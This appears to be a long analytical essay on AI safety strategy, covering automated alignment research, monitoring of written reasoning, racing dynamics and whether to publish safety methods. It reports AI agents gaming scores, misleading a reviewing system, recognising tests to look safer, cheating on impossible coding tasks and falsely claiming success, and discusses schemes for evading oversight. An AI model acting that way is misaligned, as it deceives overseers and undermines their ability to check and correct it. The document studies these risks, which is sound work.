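A company could avoid the second requirement by aligning each new model from scratch. It would then depend entirely on its tests of each model, which would make the third requirement more important.

### Whether gradual progress leaves room for repairs

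Premise 3 is easiest to defend if AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a single jump, because nobody would get a second attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason that also applies to gradual progress.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes by doing more research. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Being wrong for decades did no serious harm. But researchers who wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after deploying the system, when it could already have caused a catastrophe.

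Premise 3 therefore requires a fault that stays hidden until the system is dangerous, and damage that people can't undo. It can hold even if systems become dangerous gradually. In Exame's interview *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), MIRI president Nate Soares says that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once they could succeed, he argues, there would be no second chance to learn from a mistake.

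But slow progress can reveal more faults beforehand. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and AI companies tightened their controls afterwards. If a dangerous tendency first appears in a system too weak to do much harm, developers can repair it then, and premise 3 is wrong about that tendency. The premise is more plausible for tendencies that appear only in systems capable of hiding them, such as a tendency to behave well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Nobody knows how many important faults are of this kind.

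### Theory first, or one model at a time

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem in theory before anyone builds the system. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the appeal of this approach using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat him, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for similar guarantees about an AI system's goals, even if nobody could predict the results.

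Because a chip executes code almost perfectly, they thought the guarantees might also cover how the system rewrote itself. They mentioned Gödel machines as a starting point. These are theoretical programs that, under certain assumptions, make provably optimal improvements to themselves. A proof of this kind could meet all three requirements. It would cover every later version, and people can often check a proof they could not have found.

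Developers don't write today's AI systems line by line. They train neural networks on many problems, and a goal is harder to see in the resulting numbers than it might be in a chess program's code. Soares says in the same interview that such systems pick up whatever tendencies help them solve those problems, including cheating and accumulating resources.

The other strategy is to improve safety methods step by step on current models. Researchers get quick feedback this way, and the models have become more informative. Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers may learn just as little about the next stage of AI from today's models. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on systems that are weaker than people and whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

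### Why MIRI stopped expecting to finish

MIRI, which did more than any other organisation to develop the safety-first argument, has lost confidence in premise 4. According to the history it published with a new strategy in January 2024 (MIRI 2024), its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

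From 2013 MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations", theoretical work on how a system can reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, part of which was a search for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained by the usual methods.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the reason. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that if work was slow enough, it was better to give up and try something else.

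At first MIRI looked for another technical plan. It changed course in 2023 because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers were taking its warnings more seriously than it had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some of its staff expected. MIRI now wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they would not, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

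In a December update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI has not softened its position since. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that in October 2026 Soares still wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

MIRI described its policy work on restraint as "very unlikely to save us", but thought that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. It had once preferred safety research because a small group could do it without anyone else's cooperation, but that advantage matters little if the group can't finish the research.

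This is serious evidence against the theory-first strategy, because MIRI had believed in it for years and admitted the failure to its own donors. It is weaker evidence against premise 4 as a whole. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so a larger effort might have achieved more. MIRI is pessimistic about other researchers because it thinks most of them avoid the hardest parts of the problem, but the failure of its own project doesn't show whether that is true.

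MIRI staff also disagreed about what to conclude. One wrote in a note to the 2024 strategy that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the longer term. Another, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, thought that the agent foundations team had produced a lot of good research but that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had led to essentially nothing.

### AI researchers and ten known faults

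The best evidence for the step-by-step strategy comes from an Anthropic experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to repair ten common faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The work on each fault went as follows:

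1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model.
3. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents knew which tests these were but never saw the questions. If a method failed to improve even one of the scores, its total was zero.
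4. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

They could not train the model to copy a more capable one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The models also did better on a test the agents had not known about, and in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is modest evidence that a safety mechanism can keep working as models become more capable.

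However, the complete system reduced sycophancy without removing it. In two runs, it closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. These researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that they worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours, but the conditions favoured the AI:

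| | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 ideas across seven faults | About 150 scored methods for each fault |
| Time | Up to eight hours per person | Up to 48 hours, with five agents in parallel |
| Could revise after seeing results | No | Yes |
| Cost per hour | $150 each | About $4 each, not counting the chips used for training |

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

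The agents' low cost is more impressive than their victory. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, but they still relied on people, who had written the tests and most of the research in the survey. Of the agents' proposals for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, which came from earlier published work. The agents were good at finding and adjusting known remedies, but the experiment gives less evidence that they could invent one for an unfamiliar problem.

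In another test, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This suggests that a model can help to align a slightly more capable successor. But the final score came from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

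These results support premise 4 for faults that people have already recognised and can measure, but a self-improving system might have others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, and without a test the agents have no score to improve.

### When tests and written reasoning reveal less

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to check. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have another AI system read it, for signs of bad intentions. This method worked in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Some agents submitted the same model repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, and one wrote in its reasoning that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

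Developers can rely on reading a model's written reasoning only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model at the time had become harder to monitor. This leaves developers with less warning if a later model hides something, though it doesn't show that this model was doing so.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models are also getting better at noticing tests, finding loopholes in them and concealing some behaviour, although they don't yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan cites these findings in its article *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟*.

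Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it misbehaves in 5% of tests overall. If a later version recognises 90%, the figure falls to 1%. The developers would see a fivefold improvement, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

This makes the good results harder to interpret, because a higher safety score can come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to measure that awareness.

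Al Bayan also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, admits the company has no plan yet for aligning AI that surpasses people and is not clearly on course to have one.

### Why AI might help safety research keep up

If AI speeds up capability research while people do all the safety research, safety will fall behind. This is the main reason to automate safety research too. The systems that speed up capability research could also run thousands of safety experiments at once, and each new generation would be better at both kinds of work. Automated safety research may be needed soon. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though he says they might not.

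Safety research may not speed up as much as capability research. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want, such as whether a model solves more problems, but safety researchers often need to know how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to try. They have to infer this from indirect evidence, which takes judgment.

If people had to do a fifth of safety research but only a twentieth of capability research, and AI did the rest instantly, safety research could speed up at most fivefold and capability research at most twentyfold. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them.

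### Trusting the research before the mechanism exists

Another objection concerns the plan itself. Researchers need a safety mechanism to know whether they can trust an AI system, but they would already have to trust the AI system that provides the mechanism.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan is supposed to avoid this circularity. People start with a system weak enough for them to check, and confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goal. They use it to study and assess a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to assess the next system, handing over more of the work each time.

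People can check the first system without relying on its research, so the plan is not strictly circular. But the safety of the last system depends on every assessment before it. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and a single mistake makes the later ones unreliable, the chance that all of them are right is 60% after ten generations. It falls to 26% after 26 generations, the number that Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow in a year. A 90% chance of getting all 26 right would require each assessment to be 99.6% reliable.

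A scheming AI system could sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the systems are honest. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that judges miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

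The evidence can also mislead even when each study is sound. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10%. Copies of one AI system share the same training and are likely to share assumptions, so a large number of studies by those copies may be much less reassuring than it looks.

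The best reply is that checking work can be easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof they could not have found. Chen and colleagues judged methods by their scores on hidden questions, so nobody had to trust the agents or understand why a method worked. People already catch many of AI systems' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

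This reply is convincing for work that has a clear standard of success, but the most important judgments in safety research don't have one. Researchers have no answer key for judging whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has real power. Experts may disagree, and they may all be wrong, as the physicists were about the aether.

Researchers have proposed ways to make such questions easier. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person has to judge only the point that decides the argument. Bowkis and colleagues think that some of these smaller questions would still be hard to judge. They also argue that existing methods don't deal properly with answers that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies.

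AI agents can also produce more work than people can check. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for people to rerun and inspect, so another AI system looked for cheating. It found 39 cases (2.4%), eight of which involved attempts to mislead the system that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from cheating. But the reviewer and the system that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, like the research agents, and might have had the same blind spots. The true rate could therefore be higher, and a system that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed more often.

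Companies could give AI only work that people can check, and have people make the judgments. This answers much of the objection, but it limits how fast safety research can go. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to hand over the judgments too.

### Signs of gaining or losing ground

Since higher safety scores are ambiguous, researchers need other measurements. They could take these with each new generation of models:

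| Measurement | Safety research is gaining if | It is losing if |
|---|---|---|
| How well existing mechanisms work on the new model before anyone adjusts them | They work as well as before | They fail more often |
| How many of the new model's faults researchers predicted | They predict a growing share | More faults surprise them |
| How many deliberately planted errors reviewers find in AI-written safety research | They find as many or more, even as the research becomes more complex | They find fewer |
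| How long it takes to find and repair a serious fault | The time shrinks relative to the gap between models | New models arrive before the repairs are ready |

Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to make the predictions, using the faults of earlier generations as examples. The planted errors, an idea from Bowkis and colleagues, would be the most direct test of the plan to automate safety research, because the testers would know the right answers. If reviewers found 90% of the planted errors in one generation's work and 60% in the next, developers would have good reason to stop handing over research, even if every safety score had improved. A high detection rate would be less conclusive, because the errors people think to plant may be easier to find than the ones AI systems make.

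## Publishing safety mechanisms or building the first safe system

A safety mechanism helps only if the developer of the first self-improving system uses it, and that developer may not be the one who discovered it. Premise 5 is that the developer will use it. Those who discover the mechanism can publish it and hope that every leading developer adopts it, or they can try to build the first system and apply the mechanism themselves.

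### What adoption requires

For publication to work, a developer that might build the system has to meet four conditions:

1. It knows about the mechanism.
2. It believes that the mechanism works and is necessary.
3. It can apply the mechanism to its own systems.
4. It can bear the safety cost.

Publishing a mechanism guarantees at most the first of these four conditions. If a developer had an 80% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting all four.

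Rivals are most likely to trust a mechanism if they can repeat the experiment on their own models. This is difficult when a fault appears only in the most capable systems, because companies that are behind have none to test. Whether a rival can use the mechanism also depends on how its systems work. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for instance, is useless if the model reasons in a form that people can't read.

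Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same example to discuss the fourth condition. It recommends measuring, on realistic tasks, how much safety developers gain from readable reasoning and how much performance they lose. Researchers can then try to improve the safe design so that it loses less performance. Developers can already measure how much extra computing power some safety mechanisms need. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running a model with an early version of its jailbreak filters took 23.7% more computing power, so a company with a fixed number of chips could serve about a fifth fewer requests.

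A safety mechanism that is cheap today may cost more as AI performance improves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this with a number, *θ*, that determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *θ* is 0.5, a 10% improvement in performance lowers safety by about 5% unless the developer spends more on safety. If *θ* is zero or negative, better performance does not make safety harder. Self-driving cars are a favourable case for safety because few people would buy a fast but dangerous one.

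Safety measures also face obstacles other than lost usefulness. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls lost usefulness an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but suggests other factors might matter more. A company could resist a test that sacrifices little usefulness, for example, if the results might embarrass it.

### How human feedback training spread

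Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a published alignment method that most leading AI companies adopted. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. A model gives two or more answers to the same request, and a person chooses the best.
2. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer.
3. They train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

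Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, later called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* recounts. OpenAI then applied it to language models and used it in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Anthropic, Google and Meta used it too.

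RLHF met all four conditions. The research was public, anyone could see that the resulting models were more helpful, and the method suited the neural networks that every company was already training. It also probably improved performance rather than reducing it. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Companies therefore had a reason to adopt RLHF even if they didn't care about safety.

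Adoption still took more than five years, from the first paper to ChatGPT. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that his schedule for the early language-model work was about 2.5 times too optimistic. A mechanism discovered shortly before a takeoff might have to spread in months.

RLHF also doesn't solve the problem in premise 5. It trains a model to do what people approve of, and people can approve of something harmful because they don't understand its consequences. Christiano expected this from the beginning, and he also recognised that a model might behave well until it could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct. RLHF spread because it fixed faults that customers noticed, so its success is weak evidence about whether companies would adopt a costly method for detecting hidden ones.

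Some critics think that publishing RLHF did harm. One commenter on Christiano's post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by increasing OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because ordinary people could easily try it and hold a conversation with it. He thought training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He also expected that another team at OpenAI would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without him.

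If other people would soon have developed RLHF, his work did less good as well as less harm, because it gave safety researchers only a slightly earlier start on the harder problems. His critic remembered people defending the research on the opposite grounds, that nobody else was likely to do it. The $10 billion estimate seems too high for the effect of RLHF alone, because ChatGPT also depended on a more capable model and a better way of using it. But a method that makes AI more profitable will attract some investment, and companies will adopt such methods most readily.

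Fixing visible faults can also remove a reason to delay a release. A company might hesitate to sell a chatbot that insults customers. Once training had made the chatbot polite, the company could sell it even if more dangerous faults remained.

### How cheaper safety can lead to more risk

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar problem. Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems at a low cost and tell every company and government, but a few years later companies are deploying systems as risky as before. This could happen through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer.

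Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) use a simple example to show why breakthroughs in AI safety might not always make AI systems safer. Their *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets people explore a model of the trade-off between safety and performance.

Two companies each choose how powerful a system to build, on a scale from 0 to 100. A company's chance of winning the market is its system's share of the two systems' combined power. Each point of power adds 1 percentage point to the risk that the system causes a disaster if its company wins. Each company wants to maximise its chance of winning without a disaster.

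At first, both competitors choose 33 points of power. Each has a 50% chance of winning and a 67% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its chance of a safe win is 33%. If one doubled its power to 67, its chance of winning would rise to 67%, but its system would be safe only 33% of the time. Its chance of a safe win would fall to 22%, so neither does this.

Researchers then discover how to halve the risk at every level of power:

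1. If both companies stay at 33 points, the risk of disaster falls to 17%, and each company's chance of a safe win rises to 42%.
2. But a company that doubles its power to 67 now has a 67% chance of winning and a 67% chance of being safe. Its chance of a safe win is 44%, so doubling pays.
3. Its rival then has a 28% chance of a safe win if it stays at 33 and a 33% chance if it also goes to 67. It follows.

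Neither company can now improve its position by changing course alone. They have more powerful systems, but each has the same chance of a safe win as before the discovery, and the risk of disaster is back at 33%. Further discoveries help only after the companies reach the limit of what they can build:

| Risk added by each point of power | Power both companies choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
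| 1 percentage point | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 100 (the maximum) | 25% |
| 0.125 | 100 (the maximum) | 13% |

Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary. Companies that don't care about safety may already be at this boundary, since they have no reason to build anything less powerful. If so, a small safety improvement lowers the risk immediately. More careful companies have built less powerful systems than they could, and they may respond to the same improvement by building more powerful ones. Publishing a modest safety improvement could therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones, if the reckless companies adopt it.

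Safer systems might also move the boundary by encouraging researchers to develop more powerful technology. However, the exact cancellation in the example depends on its formula, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise the total risk in practice. In Gan's model of racing companies, faster development cancels only 26 to 34% of the gain from more productive safety research.

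Biological weapons offer a possible analogy. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager mention the argument that countries have rarely used such weapons partly because they might infect their own side. A country with a reliable vaccine would lose that reason for caution. Similarly, when an AI developer faces no rivals or legal restrictions, the danger to itself is one of the few things that discourage it from taking risks.

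A limit on capability can preserve the benefit of a better safety mechanism. If a rule had kept both companies at 33 points after the first discovery, the chance of disaster would have halved. Both companies would also have gained, because each would have had a 42% chance of a safe win instead of 33%.

### Whether to publish capability research too

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends that the United States publish alignment methods but keep capability research secret. If the country found a better way to detect deceptive answers, keeping it secret would leave adversaries with less safe systems that could still escape human control. Publishing it would make everyone safer, and the country would keep its advantage, assuming that alignment methods don't help anyone train larger models. That assumption is too simple, because a method such as RLHF can make AI more useful and attract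 more money to the race without helping anyone train a larger model.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) comes to a similar conclusion. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was probably good, but feared that publishing source code and scientific results would narrow the gap between competitors. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them would be near the front of the race.

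He gives two examples of safety measures that a close race might prevent. In the first, a safety mechanism depends on details of the finished AI system, so designing and testing it takes six months after everything else works. A team that spent those months on safety might lose its lead. In the second, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a team with a large lead could accept this temporarily while it looked for a faster safe design.

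Bostrom also expected general openness to help capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers already published most of their work. Shared code might make AI systems more alike, so one flaw could affect all of them. Similarly, if every company relied on the same published safety mechanism, an AI system that found a way around it at one company might be able to escape from all of them.

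Bostrom saw political advantages in openness. It would make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, and outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. But having many competing AI systems would not necessarily keep each of them in check. Bostrom points out that competition among many humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

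Gan reaches a different result for complete openness, where every company publishes all its capability findings at once. Each discovery then moves all the companies forward equally, so working faster doesn't improve a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, but its research still adds to the danger at every company. In the model, companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% instead of 75%.

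The two results are compatible, because partial openness brings rivals closer but still allows one of them to pull ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is 0.5 and published research cuts the front-runner's skill advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, the front-runner's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Under complete openness, a company would gain no advantage by cutting safety, because its rivals would immediately have the same results. A policy of publishing nearly everything could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

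Real publication is incomplete in three ways that Gan identifies:

- **It takes time.** A company that publishes after a delay has a head start until then. With his figures, being one month ahead of two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 35%. A three-month head start raises it to 39%, and a year to 55%.
- **Companies keep some research private.** They would have most reason to hide the discoveries that matter most.
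- **Foreign rivals can read it too.** The model covers only companies within one country, and leaves out what its foreign competitors would do with the findings.

Inspectors would therefore have to verify that companies weren't hiding anything, which would be as hard as verifying a limit on research. Publication might also reduce funding for AI because, as Bostrom notes, companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from keeping it to themselves. He treats this as a possible drawback of openness, but a supporter of the slowdown argument would see it as an advantage.

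### What companies share and what they keep

AI companies publish safety frameworks, model reports and some of their methods. Anthropic, for example, published the experiment in which AI agents repaired known faults. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

AI companies share some information privately. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. This can help a company block an attack that a competitor has already seen, without telling other attackers how it works.

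Companies reveal much less about how they train their models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outside researchers therefore have less to study when they investigate whether such reasoning reliably warns of bad behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that companies should disclose more about their use of human feedback, because some details could help auditors identify risks.

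Some secrecy protects the public, because knowing exactly how a filter works makes it easier to evade. But the details companies withhold are often the ones a rival would need to apply a safety mechanism to its own systems. A short description may be enough for a large company to reconstruct those details, but not for a smaller one.

### The case for arriving first

A careful developer could avoid the problem of adoption by building the first self-improving system itself. It would gain a lead, use that time to make the system safe, and then deploy the system to protect people from less careful developers. Without the last step, a rival could build an unsafe system a few months later, and the careful developer would only have postponed the danger. Amodei thinks well-designed AI systems will probably be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

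Yudkowsky wanted to build the first safe system long before today's AI companies existed. The discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes a video from 2011 or earlier in which he said that someone had to build a friendly AI and "'Someone' is us." According to one participant, MIRI aimed until about 2016 to build an AI that would govern the world according to human values. It then began to think about a limited system that could stabilise the world and give people time to solve the rest of the problem.

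Such a system would perform what MIRI called a pivotal act, such as destroying the world's AI chips to prevent anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. Participants in the discussion disagree about whether MIRI intended to perform such an act itself. One remembers conversations at MIRI about possible pivotal acts. Another, who spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, says the main plan was always to make technical progress, build a wider research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly.

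A small organisation would have had trouble winning such a race. In Open Philanthropy's October 2013 *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of existing techniques. A system designed for safety from the beginning would be very different, so MIRI would have had to win with a slower method. One participant in the later debate recalls that MIRI expected the first AGI to be so far ahead that it could be much less efficient than it might have been without losing its lead.

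Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan was bad even if nobody could have known how hard alignment would be. He gives five reasons:

- MIRI would have relied on its own new or controversial theory of what moral values are.
- A small team was unlikely to find every hidden safety problem in time.
- A few people would at some point have had enough power to transform or destroy the world.
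- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this power if they had understood the plan.
- The plan predictably inspired competitors and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to gain attention.

The second reason leads to a dilemma. Even if alignment was easy, a small team could never be confident enough of that to launch the system. A careful team would therefore have stopped, and the plan would have achieved nothing, while launching anyway would have been reckless.

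Dai supports the fifth reason by pointing to the origins of DeepMind. Its co-founder Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

One commenter, who describes his reply as a quarter devil's advocacy, objects that Yudkowsky may have encouraged competitors by talking about AGI, but not by trying to build it. He argues that DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to fail, so they had no reason to race against it. He accepts the other four criticisms but thinks they would apply to anyone who built superintelligence, including a large international project. In his view, supporters of the plan always knew it was very bad and thought every alternative was worse.

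He is right that the plan's faults aren't enough to reject it unless there is a better alternative. Dai preferred to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses who could work on alignment. The commenter doubts that this would help, because today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. But delay could be useful even without more geniuses, so their disagreement depends partly on premise 2. Going first might be the least bad choice for a team that knew how to build a safe system if restraint is infeasible, but starting another project makes restraint harder if it is possible.

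Max Tegmark has criticised the same strategy when countries pursue it. In 2024, Amodei supported an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to bargain with other states. Tegmark replied that this made sense only in an ordinary arms race, where the winner benefits. He argued that if nobody knows how to control AGI, countries are in a "suicide race", and it doesn't matter which finishes first.

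Tegmark pointed out that governments require numerical limits on the risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors, but nobody can provide such limits for AGI. He wanted countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that their developers could show to be controllable. A critic answered that even a harmless assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark agreed that safety standards would probably have to forbid completely unrestricted assistants.

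His argument will not persuade someone who thinks AGI is likely to be controllable and a permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. Tegmark answered that even such a person should not build AGI without a convincing plan for keeping control of it. This is reasonable if waiting is possible, but it doesn't address what a democracy should do when it is sure a dictatorship is about to build AGI.

### What a short lead can buy

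Suppose that a front-runner needs six months of extra work to make its system completely safe, as in Bostrom's example, or that it needs two years. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Bova and colleagues later extended, the front-runner's safety level is its advantage divided by its enmity. If both the advantage and the cost of safety are measured in months, the chance that the system is safe is:

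| Lead | Six months of work, enmity 1 | Six months of work, enmity 0.5 | Two years of work, enmity 1 | Two years of work, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 33% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 months | 50% | 100% | 13% | 25% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With an enmity of 0.5, a front-runner can spend twice its lead on safety, because its rival is reluctant to risk a disaster by overtaking. But the table is calculated as if each month of work adds the same amount of safety. If a half-finished mechanism gives no protection, a three-month lead doesn't help when the work takes six months.

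A mechanism that permanently slows development uses up the lead more gradually. If both companies otherwise advance at the same steady speed, a three-month lead lasts 30 months for a front-runner that slows down by 10%, and six months for one that slows down by half. If the mechanism made development a hundred times slower, the rival would catch up in just over three months.

Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese companies are only somewhat further behind. A front-runner might lose its lead even sooner if a rival stole its model. It could therefore do little safety work before others caught up, unless AI did much of that work. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, three months would be worth 30 months of ordinary research. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, three months could be worth at most 15. Either would be a large gain, but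 the front-runner would have to trust research by systems it had not yet shown to be safe.

Redwood Research also argues that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable but rushed developer, because a developer that already has a very useful system has less need for more usefulness and can give some up. This is a fair argument for a single developer with a secure lead. In a race, competitors can use the same argument to justify speeding up, and their progress reduces the lead that was supposed to let the developer give up usefulness for safety.

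### Helping a rival instead

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a way to lengthen the lead. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

If one of three racing companies kept such a promise, two would remain, which in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. The model leaves out the researchers and chips that the third company could contribute. The front-runner could increase the benefit by using them for safety, or reduce or eliminate it by using them to go faster.

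Under the promise, OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared the right values and was careful enough, so a rival could not count on its help and had little reason to slow down in advance. Competition law might also prevent two large companies from combining their work. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that AI development needed pacing, yet they were still competing to build the most capable models.

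Amodei wants other companies to copy Anthropic's published methods and responsible practices, which is closer to publishing safety mechanisms than to building the first safe system. He calls this a "race to the top", and writes that he does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before careless developers finish an unsafe one, though Anthropic's strategy might look like that. He adds that a company can get others to copy it to some extent even if it isn't leading.

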